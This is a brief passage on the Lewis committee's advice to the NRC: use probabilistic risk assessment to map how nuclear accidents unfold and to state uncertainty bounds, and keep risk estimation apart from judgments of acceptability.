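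Lewis and colleagues recommended a middle course. Where data were inadequate, they advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to use the method to map how accidents could unfold and to state the limits of its knowledge, without pressure to quantify more than bounds. This doesn't remove the political objection, since people can dispute bounds too. The NRC's study had at least separated estimating the risk of nuclear power from judging whether that risk was acceptable, and left the judgment to a broader part of society than the 60 people who had worked on it.
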